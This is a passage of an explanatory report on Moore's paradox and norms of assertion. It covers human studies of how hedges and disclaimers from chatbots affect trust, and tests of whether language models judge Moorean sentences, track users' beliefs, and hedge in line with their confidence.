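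The experiments support this account, because people accepted Moorean sentences more readily when the first half expressed a point of view other than the speaker's. In "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", the first half can report the timetable, so the listener needn't assume the speaker believes it. Several features of a sentence can produce this shift in point of view, but people never found the Moorean sentences as acceptable as the ordinary ones.

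The other accounts can also explain the improvement. The silent "I know" can belong to the railway rather than the speaker, as with Wittgenstein's announcer. A defender of the knowledge norm can say that someone who reads out a timetable isn't vouching for it. The main advantage of the mindreading account is simplicity. It relies on people tracking each other's beliefs, which they already do for many other purposes, and it needs no hidden words or special rule.

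The ChatGPT result is more surprising. Someone convinced that ChatGPT has no beliefs could accept "It is raining, but I don't think that" as an accurate report, just as Robin's classmates would accept her comment on a line from the worksheet. Participants didn't reason this way, or not enough to rate the Moorean sentences as highly as the ordinary ones.

People may think that ChatGPT has beliefs, or they may attribute beliefs to any fluent text without meaning to, and would deny it if asked. They could also be playing along, as Mallory's fictionalism would suggest, or judging the words with little attention to their source. An experimenter could test this last possibility by attributing the same sentences to something nobody thinks has a mind, such as fridge magnets that fell into place by chance. If the ratings stayed the same, the ChatGPT label probably wasn't affecting them either.

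None of these explanations depends on what goes on inside ChatGPT. Readers would find a Moorean sentence odd even if it were said by a character in a novel, who has no beliefs. So the result can't show whether ChatGPT asserts or believes anything. It does suggest that a chatbot that states a fact and then denies having beliefs will sound wrong to its users, even if the denial is true.

### Whose opinion the first half expresses

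Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, had earlier used a simpler method. They showed people sentences such as "Murder is common but I don't think that it is common" and asked whether each one made sense. They also tested the same sentences with a name in place of "I", as in "Murder is common but Bill doesn't think that it is common". People accepted the sentences about Bill much more often. Replacing "common" with "wrong" made no detectable difference.

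The share of people who hear the paradox is less clear. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén recruited 320 people for four studies but analysed only 204 people's answers. As an attention check, they excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person Moorean sentences in a study, or who rejected more than half of the matching sentences about somebody else. Random clicking can't easily account for so many exclusions. Each participant judged four sentences of each kind, so a person clicking at random would pass about 47% of the time, and roughly two thirds of the participants would have had to click at random for this many to fail. People who pressed the same button every time would always fail, so carelessness may still explain many of the exclusions. But some of the excluded participants probably thought the Moorean sentences were fine, so the studies show how large the difference between the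 two kinds of sentence is only for people who hear the paradox.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén mainly wanted to know whether calling something wrong expresses disapproval as plainly as stating a fact expresses belief. If it does, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as bad as "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong". People found the disapproval sentence bad, but less bad than the other. In the first study to include it, their willingness to accept it didn't differ significantly from chance.

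They suspected that some participants took "Murder is wrong" as a report of what society thinks. So in another study they added "that's my opinion" after the first half, and the gap between the sentences about "I" and the sentences about other people widened. "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it" sounds worse because the first half can only be the speaker's own view. The reverse happens with "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't," which sounds better because the first half can be read as the railway's timetable.

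Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner found greater acceptance of the moral sentences in a larger study, which Bauer (2026) summarises in *Talk*, a notice on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. Their 1,200 participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. Willemsen and Baumgartner conclude that moral claims don't express disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief. The two teams differ over how bad the sentences about disapproval are, but neither result casts doubt on the original paradox about belief.

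"According to the guidebook, the bridge opened in 1932, but I don't think it did" shouldn't sound odd to anyone, because it attributes the date to the guidebook. A chatbot that states the date in its own voice cites no such source, and the ChatGPT result suggests that readers don't attribute the claim to another source, such as the company or the training data, on their own.

### Which rule people apply to speakers

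Other experimenters have asked people when a speaker may assert something. In 2013 John Turri described Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and found that most people thought she should not tell a guest that she owns one. This suggests that people require an assertion to be true, and perhaps known. Kneer, in *The norm of assertion* (2018), described a woman who reads the time off a stopped station clock. Some 85% of participants thought it appropriate or permissible for her to give the wrong time, though only 24% thought she knew it, and Kneer concluded that people require only justified belief. Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, replied that Kneer's answer options had skewed the comparison between asserting and knowing. When Turri asked about a man's reasonable but false claim that his friend drives an American car, 93% said he should make it if the options were "should"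 and "should not", but only 22% if they were "actually should" and "only thinks he should". According to Kneer and Marsili, a further study by Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) found that most people had taken Turri's original question to be about what would serve Maria's aims, not about what the rules allow. After Marsili and Wiegmann reworded it, most people said that she could make the claim. Hardly anyone said that she had broken a rule inadvertently, which is a problem for defenders of the knowledge norm who say that such speakers break the rule but have an excuse. Kneer and Marsili are parties to the dispute, and Turri's results show that answers depend heavily on the wording. Still, the evidence on what people *permit* favours justified belief, and Turri accepts that this may differ from what people think a speaker should say.

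A justified-belief rule would allow anyone with good evidence to say "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did." If people do apply that rule, something else must make the sentence sound absurd. Mindreading could explain the absurdity if listeners assume that people who state something flatly know it, rather than just believe it.

Kneer now leads a project on whether people hold chatbots to the same rule. HERA's *NIHAI*, the project's page, lists several studies that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and for people, with papers in preparation. The rule may not carry over. In another study from the same project, Kneer and Viehoff found that people judge AI systems and humans by different moral standards. When a decision involved a hard trade-off, participants were more likely to want an AI system than a human to choose the fair option, even if that somewhat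 reduced the overall benefit.

Research on confident speakers suggests what people gain by hedging. Kneer and Marsili report that listeners find confident statements more persuasive than hesitant ones, but that confidence can damage a speaker's reputation if the information proves unreliable. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) found that speakers who were confident on good grounds kept their reputations even when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who were confident on poor grounds lost some credibility even when they turned out to be right. So hedging protects a speaker mostly when her evidence is weak. This fits Benton and van Elswyk's view that a speaker is responsible for being in the position she presents herself as having. The effect also depends on listeners finding out what evidence the speaker had. An archivist can show a colleague the photograph with the date on the back, but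 someone who reads a bare date from a chatbot can usually find out only whether it was right.

### Doubting the source and believing the sentence

*How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* (2025) found that people believed the content of sentences labeled as AI-generated even when they considered the source unreliable. They also accepted the sentences' presuppositions. For example, someone who reads "The museum's second café has closed" normally accepts that the museum had a second café, although the sentence doesn't state it. Participants behaved in much the same way in a second experiment, which replaced the AI with an unreliable human.

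This needn't be irrational, since it is reasonable to believe a sentence that is plausible regardless of its source. But a person who thinks a source is often wrong should, other things being equal, have less confidence in each thing she learns from it. If doubts about the source have little effect on belief in particular sentences, a warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" could convince users that the chatbot is unreliable and still leave them believing most of its answers.

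Believing an answer is also different from relying on it. A museum employee might believe the chatbot's date and still look it up before sending the caption to the printer. To find out whether a caveat helps her, experimenters need to know what she does when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes several earlier studies of how people respond to a system's expressed confidence. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers from a language model with answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure". The hedged answers lowered users' confidence and made them less likely to accept what they read. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people numerical confidence scores. People followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence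 ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. A hedge gives a user reason to look elsewhere, which helps only if she has a better source. Poelitz and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for the point that even a well-calibrated confidence estimate has to be communicated effectively to the user.

Their own experiment uses a puzzle in which a human Helper can see a target pattern of four blocks and an AI Worker can see 24 similar-looking pieces. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker picks one, places it and reports back. The Helper can't see the Worker's board, so if she asks for "the pink piece" and the Worker takes the wrong pink piece, its message may be her only clue to the mistake.

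Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded games in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, played the Worker, and asked them to act as the Helper. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded, then chose whether to proceed, undo the move, ask the Worker to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right, so a good Helper would have refused most of them.

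There were five groups of about 42 people. One group saw the Worker's original messages. A second saw the same messages with an accurate description of the piece the Worker actually placed. The experimenters, who knew the answers, gave a third group the descriptions and added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For a fourth group, they put the same hedges wherever the model's estimates were most spread out among different pieces. The last group saw the original messages with the board.

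| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Good decisions per 100 placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 | 42 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56 |
| Description and hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67 |
| Description and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54 |
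| Original message and board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates, assuming that 36 placements in 100 are right. A decision is good if the participant accepts a right placement or does not accept a wrong one. By this measure, people who saw only the original messages did much worse than someone who never accepted a placement. That person would make 64 good decisions in 100, but would never finish a puzzle.

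People who saw hedges on wrong placements did about as well as people who could see the board. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points without making the Worker sound less confident, and adding hedges cut it by another 21. A Helper who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the Worker placed a pink circle can see the mistake without a hedge. A chatbot user would get the same kind of help from seeing the inscription or newspaper report behind a date.

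Hedges based on the model's uncertainty didn't help. People in that group made slightly fewer good decisions than people with the description alone, although the difference in how well the two groups told right answers from wrong ones wasn't statistically significant. The two sets of hedges had identical wording and made the Worker sound about equally unsure, so participants couldn't tell which kind they were reading.

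### What hedges did to individual placements

The next table compares acceptance of the same placements by people who saw the description alone and by people who also saw hedges.

| Who chose where to hedge | Placement | Description alone | Group with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Experimenters | Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% |
| Experimenters | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
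| Model's uncertainty | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Model's uncertainty | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Model's uncertainty | Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

When the experimenters added hedges to wrong placements, acceptance of those placements fell from 59% to 34%. When the model's uncertainty led to hedges on right placements, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The first drop is statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues report the second only descriptively, and it rests on 13 placements, so its exact size is unreliable. It is still a large drop, and it affected the answers that people had been most willing to accept.

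The model's hedges were poor evidence of error. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. A participant who knew this should have lowered her confidence that a hedged placement was correct only from about 36% to 31%. Participants could not have known this, and they reacted as people reasonably do when a partner admits to being unsure.

These results count against treating hedges as pure disclaimers, at least from the listener's side, because people mostly took a hedge to be about the placement it accompanied. A pure disclaimer gives no reason to doubt one claim more than another. When the experimenters' hedges appeared on a wrong placement, the Worker's apparent confidence fell by about 50 points out of 100, but in the same group it fell by only 11 to 15 points on placements without a hedge.

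People who saw the experimenters' hedges also became a little less willing to accept the unhedged placements, as though the hedges had lowered their opinion of the Worker. This is odd, because a listener who thinks a speaker's hedges are well placed should become *more* confident in the unhedged claims. The lower acceptance did no harm here because the Worker was usually wrong, but it could lead people to reject correct answers from a system that is usually right. People who saw the model's hedges accepted slightly more of the unhedged placements, including the wrong ones, so the effect may not be stable.

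If a hedge retracted a claim, the Helper would lose the Worker's word that it had placed the right piece, but she could still judge the placement by the description. If the hedge only weakened the claim, she would also keep a little of the Worker's word. Either way, she should still tell good descriptions from bad ones. Among placements that the model's uncertainty flagged, people who saw no hedges accepted the right ones 30 percentage points more often than the wrong ones. With hedges, the gap shrank to 8 points. Poelitz and colleagues describe people as deferring to the uncertainty, which seems apt. The hedge apparently led participants to discount evidence in front of them that the placement was right.

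So "weakened claim" is the closest of the three readings, but some people may have discounted the claim far more than the hedge warranted. The averages also don't show how individuals responded. If 34% of people accept a hedged placement, everyone may have become somewhat more cautious, or most people may treat the claim as withdrawn while the others ignore the hedge. The options participants chose when they didn't accept would help distinguish these possibilities, because asking the Worker to verify a placement treats its claim as tentative, while giving a new instruction is closer to treating it as withdrawn.

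Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about everyday use. Participants judged recorded games, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle, and people may be more careful, or less patient, when the result affects them. A misplaced puzzle piece is also easier to correct than a wrong drug dose or a missed filing deadline. The experiment also can't show what the *speaker* does by hedging, because the experimenters wrote the most helpful hedges themselves and added them to the output of a model that had expressed no doubt. Participants took these hedges for the Worker's own uncertainty.

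### Fixed warnings

A footer can only make people more cautious about every answer, and whether that helps depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a footer lowered acceptance from 79% to 50%, for right and wrong answers alike. If the system were right 36% of the time, the share of good decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) would rise from about 42% to 50%. If it were right 90% of the time, that share would fall from about 73% to 50%.

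In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a general disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data affected how trustworthy the chatbot seemed and how credible people found its information. The 508 participants judged a chatbot that provided information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Both measures are sensible, but a change in either wouldn't show that the disclaimer helps people catch mistakes. To test that, experimenters would have to show the same disclaimer with right and wrong answers and compare how often people accept each kind, as Poelitz and colleagues did with hedges.

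The three readings lead to different predictions for such a test. If people take a footer as a disclaimer of responsibility, they should accept as many answers as they would without it. If they take it as weakening every claim, they should accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they took it as a retraction, they would have no reason to consult the chatbot, so people who keep using one don't read its footer that way.

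People's experience with a chatbot may also influence them more than the warning in its footer. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues discuss, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Someone who has read a hundred good answers, each with the same warning, has plenty of evidence that they can ignore it on the next one.

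## Tests of whether models recognise Moorean sentences

People find "It is raining, but I don't think that" odd, even when ChatGPT says it. A chatbot that states a fact and then denies believing it may not recognise the conflict. To find out whether language models recognise it, Zheng and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge such sentences, in what appears to be the first test of Moore's paradox on models.

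### Judging what Robin says

The test used 200 simple statements that anyone could check by looking, such as "The side gate is closed". Each one went into three sentences:

- a Moorean sentence, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that";
- a coherent sentence, "The side gate is closed, but that's okay";
- a contradiction, "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

In each prompt, Zheng and colleagues presented the sentence as something a person called Robin had said and asked whether it made sense. They worded the question in five ways so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing. They also asked for ratings from 1 to 7, which gave similar results. Eleven of the twelve models have weights that anyone can download and come from three families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon. The twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Every model answered once with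 reasoning off and once with reasoning on, where it wrote out a chain of thought before answering.

Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often and contradictions least often, as people do. Only Haiku with reasoning on departed from this order. In the sample of its reasoning that Zheng and colleagues analysed, Haiku rejected the Moorean sentence every time, so it could hardly rank that sentence above a contradiction. Reasoning lowered acceptance of Moorean sentences in every model family, but by very different amounts. Qwen and Haiku came to reject them, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably bring a model's judgements closer to people's, and it moved Haiku's further away.

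A model could get this order right just by memorising that "but I don't believe that" is a bad way to end a sentence. Zheng and colleagues therefore changed the wording but kept the meaning, using endings such as "but I don't believe that is the case". They also put other material, such as a remark about the back gate, between the two halves of the sentence. No model family accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals, though a few individual models did. Gemma 31B and Haiku, without reasoning, accepted "but I don't think it is" more often, perhaps because it can sound like "I think it isn't".

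Then they kept the words and changed what Robin was doing. In the classroom case, she reads the first half of the Moorean sentence from her worksheet, so the sentence should be acceptable. The table shows how many percentage points acceptance rose when Robin read aloud instead of making her own remark.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence whose first half is on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
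| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The coherent sentence is a weak control because models already accept it, leaving little room for an increase. "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" is a better control. It is also Moorean, but "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin can't just be reading it aloud. Measured against that control, reading aloud raises acceptance by 57 points with reasoning and 30 without. The models are responding to whether Robin is asserting the first half of the sentence, which recognising a memorised string couldn't explain.

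### The Rational Speech Act model

To test whether the language models reach their verdicts by reasoning about what Robin could sensibly say, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act model. As Goodman and Frank explain in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), it treats a listener as someone who infers what a helpful speaker meant from her choice of words.

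The model has three parts. Here *s* is a situation, *u* is a sentence, P(*s*) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

1. A literal listener rules out every situation in which the sentence is false: L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) if *u* is true in *s*, and 0 otherwise.
2. A speaker favours sentences that would lead the literal listener to her actual situation: S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ L₀(*s* | *u*).
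3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from that speaker: L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*).

(Fuller versions also let longer sentences cost more and let speakers be more or less consistent in picking the best one.)

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, illustrates this with four cookies. Alex may have eaten any number of them, and the speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all. "Some" is literally true if Alex ate one, two, three or four, so a literal listener who hears it gives each number a 25% chance. If Alex ate all four, "all" would give the literal listener the right answer with certainty and "some" would give it a 25% chance, so the speaker says "all" four times as often, or 80% of the time. The pragmatic listener takes this into account, so when she hears "some", she puts the chance that Alex ate all four at only about 6%. By much the same reasoning,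 a listener may take "I think it was 1932" as a hint that the speaker doesn't know the date.

If all the situations are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's choice depends on how many situations each sentence is true in. A sentence that is true in three situations has an informativity of one third, and one that is true in only one has an informativity of 1. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows that the speaker's formula then splits into truth, informativity and economy, which match three of Grice's rules for cooperative conversation.

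### Four situations for one sentence

Zheng and colleagues first apply the model to Robin on paper. Let *p* be "The side gate is closed". Robin can say *p*, say that the gate isn't closed, say that she doesn't know whether it is, or produce the Moorean sentence. She could be in any of four situations:

- **Informed:** the gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it.
- **Ignorant:** the gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no view.
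- **Uneasy:** the gate is closed and looked closed when she checked, but it is always open at this hour, and she can't help believing that it is open now.
- **Reading:** the gate is open and she knows it, but someone has asked her to read out notes that have it closed.

| | *p* | not *p* | "I don't know whether *p*" | Moorean sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | true | false | false | false |
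| Ignorant | true | false | true | true |
| Uneasy | true | false | true | true |
| Reading | false | true | false | false |
| Informativity | .33 | 1 | .50 | .50 |

A model in which speakers can say any true sentence, but only true ones, gets two of these situations wrong. When Robin is ignorant, three sentences are true, and weighting them by informativity gives *p* a share of .25 and the other two about .38 each. The model therefore predicts that someone with no idea about the gate will often say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This is Moore's original case, which should be absurd. When Robin is reading the notes aloud, the Moorean sentence would be acceptable, but the model rules it out because the gate is open.

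The repair is to replace "true" with "permitted", where what is permitted depends on what Robin is doing. Reading aloud requires her only to say what is on the page, so when she reads she may say *p* or the Moorean sentence, and nothing else. Their informativity stays as it was. *P* is true in three of the four situations, which gives 1/3 (.33), and the Moorean sentence is true in two, which gives 1/2 (.50). Each share is the sentence's own informativity divided by the total:

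*p*: .33 ÷ (.33 + .50) = .40

Moorean sentence: .50 ÷ (.33 + .50) = .60

Nobody reading from notes weighs informativity like this, so the exact shares mean little. The tests on the models depend only on whether a share is zero.

When Robin is asserting, whether she may say the Moorean sentence depends on the norm of assertion. Zheng and colleagues compare the belief norm with a justification norm, "assert *p* only if you have proper justification for it". Both forbid the sentence when Robin is ignorant, since she has neither belief nor evidence. They differ in the uneasy case, where her check of the gate justifies *p* and she can tell that she doesn't believe it. The justification norm therefore lets her say both halves, while the belief norm forbids the first half and lets her say, falsely, that the gate isn't closed.

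Zheng and colleagues count the Moorean sentence as acceptable in the uneasy case, like the remark of the woman on the glass skywalk. This judgement requires the justification norm. A defender of the knowledge norm would disagree, because Robin can't know that the gate is closed while believing that it is open.

### What the models expect Robin to say

To get situations for the tests, Zheng and colleagues asked each model why Robin might have said each of the four sentences. They collected about 10,500 suggestions per sentence and sorted them into 12 situations. These include the four above, one in which Robin teases a worried friend, and one in which she is so tired that she says the wrong words. They then asked every model three separate questions: whether a sentence is true in a given situation, how likely Robin is to say it there, and how likely each situation is if she has said it. The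 answers to the second question give the model's speaker, and the answers to the third give its listener.

Almost none of the models behaved as if Robin could say whatever was true. In the ignorant case, no model expected her to say *p* or the Moorean sentence, with or without reasoning. Qwen, Gemma and Haiku matched the belief norm best, and reasoning widened the gap between that norm and the justification norm. K2 with reasoning matched both norms equally well.

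The pattern is clearest in the uneasy case. With reasoning, Haiku gave 61% of its rating to "the gate isn't closed", 20% to "I don't know whether it is", 12% to *p* and 7% to the Moorean sentence. The highest rating therefore went to the sentence that matches what Robin believes but contradicts what she saw when she checked. Nearly all the other models also rated that false statement as something she might well say.

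This is weaker evidence about norms than it looks, because the question was how *likely* Robin is to say each sentence, and people usually say what they believe whether or not they ought to. Turri's experiments on people showed how much answers can depend on wording like this. The knowledge norm also wasn't among the candidates. It would forbid Robin to say that the gate isn't closed, since that is false, but its defenders would still expect her to say it, because she wrongly thinks she knows it.

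### Listeners that don't match their speakers

If a model's listener reasons about its speaker, it should connect the Moorean sentence only with situations in which the speaker would say it. Zheng and colleagues took all the situations in which a model's speaker would not say the sentence and measured how often its listener still considered them possible. The rate was between .27 and .58 with reasoning on, depending on the family, and between .02 and .34 with reasoning off. The opposite mismatch, in which the listener rejects a sentence that the speaker would say, was rarer and changed little. Only K2 36B's listener matched its speaker in every situation with reasoning on.

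Most of the mismatches came from situations in which the gate is closed and Robin believes it isn't, including the uneasy case. In these situations, the listener accepts the Moorean sentence, as Zheng and colleagues think it should, but the speaker departs from their intended answer. The mismatch rate therefore measures inconsistency within a model, not mistakes about the paradox.

It also depends on the cutoff for "would not say it". Models often give one or two percentage points to sentences that Robin would never say, so Zheng and colleagues ignored any share below a baseline, which they took from two situations with obvious answers. Haiku's baseline was high because it gave 14% to "I don't know whether *p*" even when Robin had looked and correctly believed that the gate was open. Its 7% for the Moorean sentence in the uneasy case therefore counted as zero.

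Even small speaker shares, however, affect what a listener should infer. Haiku's speaker gave the Moorean sentence a 7% share in the uneasy case, and its shares for that sentence add up to 78 percentage points over the 12 situations. If the situations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the uneasy case a probability of 7/78, or about 9%, slightly more than an even split would. Haiku's listener gave it 15%. If the 7% is noise, Haiku's speaker and listener results are inconsistent. If it reflects a rare but possible remark, the listener has only overestimated the probability of the uneasy case. Other mismatches are harder to explain. For example, Gemma 31B's speaker gave the Moorean sentence 0% when Robin was teasing her friend, but its listener gave that situation 10%.

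A gap between speaking and listening wouldn't make models unlike people, either. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that psychologists treat producing and understanding language as related but distinct abilities, and cites a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding usually came first. Zheng and colleagues didn't put their speaker and listener questions to people, so nobody knows how well a human listener's answers would match her own predictions about Robin.

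### Remembering Moore

In the rewording and classroom tests, Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues also had another model break down 1,741 traces into steps. These traces covered the Moorean sentence without context, in the uneasy case and in the reading case. Across all the models, Moore's paradox appeared by name in 47% of these traces, and the claim that sincere assertion implies belief appeared in 48%.

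When the sentence came without context, the models went from such a rule to the answer "no" in 70% of the traces. When Robin was reading notes aloud, they mostly reinterpreted the first half as a report of the notes and answered "yes". Some models applied the rule rigidly. In the uneasy case, Haiku mentioned it in every trace and rejected the sentence in about half of them, although Zheng and colleagues had designed the situation to make the sentence acceptable. They found no trace in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she may assert. They conclude that the models recall a rule about a well-known kind of sentence and don't derive the answer from what asserting requires of a speaker.

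The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the contrast with reasoning about speakers seems too sharp. "Sincere assertion implies belief" is a rule about speakers, and roughly the one Moore gave. A model that drops the rule because Robin is only reading takes into account what she is doing with her words. A philosophy student might answer the same way and still understand the paradox. The traces may also give an inaccurate account of how the models reached their answers, and Zheng and colleagues treat them only as further behaviour to study.

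Still, few people in the human experiments can have been recalling Moore, so models and people probably produce the same ranking in different ways. Testing a less famous sentence with a similar clash, such as "Close the door! I don't know if you will", would help to show how much recall matters. A model should do worse on this sentence than on Moore's if it relies on recognising Moore's, but not if it understands what orders require of a speaker.

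### Sentences (1), (2) and (3) remain untested

These tests used only the omissive belief version of Moorean sentences, "*p*, but I don't believe that". The sentences were in English, built from templates, and the speaker was always Robin. The only proprietary model tested was Haiku, which is small by Anthropic's standards, so the strongest systems in use may behave differently.

The knowledge version would make a harder test. The rule in the traces is about belief, and that rule alone gives no reason to reject sentence (1), "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did". To reject (1), a model would need a separate rule about knowledge, or would have to consider whether the speaker is in a position to make the claim. Sentence (2), "but I may not know that", would be harder still. Philosophers disagree about how bad it is, so a model has no agreed answer to repeat.

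The closest work to sentence (3), "but I might be wrong", is on logical inference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests what models infer from sentences with words like "probably". It builds on a 2024 study by Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang, who found that models made basic errors and gave inconsistent judgements when reasoning with "might" and "must". A model that mishandles "might" could easily misjudge (3). But both studies test what follows from a sentence, while the question about (3) is whether someone can sensibly say it.

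Zheng and colleagues also did not look at the models' own caveats. A model could reject "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that" when Robin says it, yet tell a user that it has no beliefs and then state a date. There is some reason to expect that a model can judge other people's sentences well without producing good ones itself. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, used a game in which a speaker chooses a clue to place a value on a scale between two opposite concepts. They found that language models are not good pragmatic speakers.

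### When a user says "I believe"

Models have a related problem with users who report their own beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions for testing whether models can distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

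In 2025 the same team published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, but when he asks what fraction he believes they use, it replies that the idea is a myth.

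The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same trouble. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the task to 10 open-weight models and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember", and it reversed to −14 for "I seriously doubt". (The figure for "remember" may overstate the problem. Strictly speaking, people can't remember things that never happened, so "no" is a defensible answer when X is false.)

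Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to task confusion, in which the models answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. Adding an instruction had a large effect. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when X was false.

| What the user says | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48% | 37% | 81% |
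| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

So the models can usually do the task, and mostly fail because they fact-check instead. Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce fact-checking by weakening the models' attention to X while they wrote their answers. This raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% in one Llama model but had little effect on the other nine models.

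The confusion makes more sense if "I believe" is a hedge. Someone who says "I believe the bridge opened in 1942" is usually offering a date tentatively, and a helpful listener corrects it if it's wrong. The models seem to take the phrase this way even when the next question is plainly about the user's state of mind. This would also explain why they do so much better with Mary, since a user who reports Mary's belief may not share it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, recommends that a system register the belief first and check the fact afterwards.

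Larger models seem to be better at tracking what other people know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which sensitivity to what others know grew with size. But in Nguyen and Salim's tests, Qwen3.5 27B acknowledged 85% of users' false beliefs, while Qwen3.5 35B, which is larger overall but uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, acknowledged 33%.

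Zheng and colleagues tested the same Qwen models but under different settings. With reasoning on, the Qwen models rejected nearly every Moorean sentence presented without context, usually citing Moore. But when a user says "I believe that X" and X is false, Qwen3.5 35B fails about two times in three to confirm that the user believes X.

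## Measurements of whether models' hedges track their confidence

A model's hedge weakens a claim only if it accompanies lower confidence in that claim; otherwise it is just a disclaimer. To check this, researchers need to estimate the model's confidence without relying on the hedge they are testing.

### Asking the same question again

The usual method relies on the fact that language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model that has firmly learned a date should give it nearly every time, while a model that is guessing should vary. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, take a sentence from a model's answer, collect 20 more answers to the same question, and have a second model compare each one with the sentence. A new answer counts as 0 if it agrees with the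 sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and ½ if the comparison is unclear. Writing *x* for these scores, the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence *s* is

conf(*s*) = 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) ÷ 20.

Suppose the sentence is "I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". Of the 20 further answers, 15 give 1932, three give 1930, and two say only that it opened before the Second World War. The scores add up to 3 + (2 × ½) = 4, so the model's confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If the same model's confidence in the dates it states without a hedge is usually about 0.98, "I think" marks a weaker claim.

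This confidence score measures consistency, so a model that has learned the wrong year and gives it 20 times out of 20 gets a confidence of 1. Human annotators agreed with 98% of the 300 comparisons they checked from the second model, which shows that the counting is reliable but not that a consistent model is sure of its answer. A person can repeat a stock phrase without much confidence in it, and perhaps a model can too.

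### Comparing the words with the confidence

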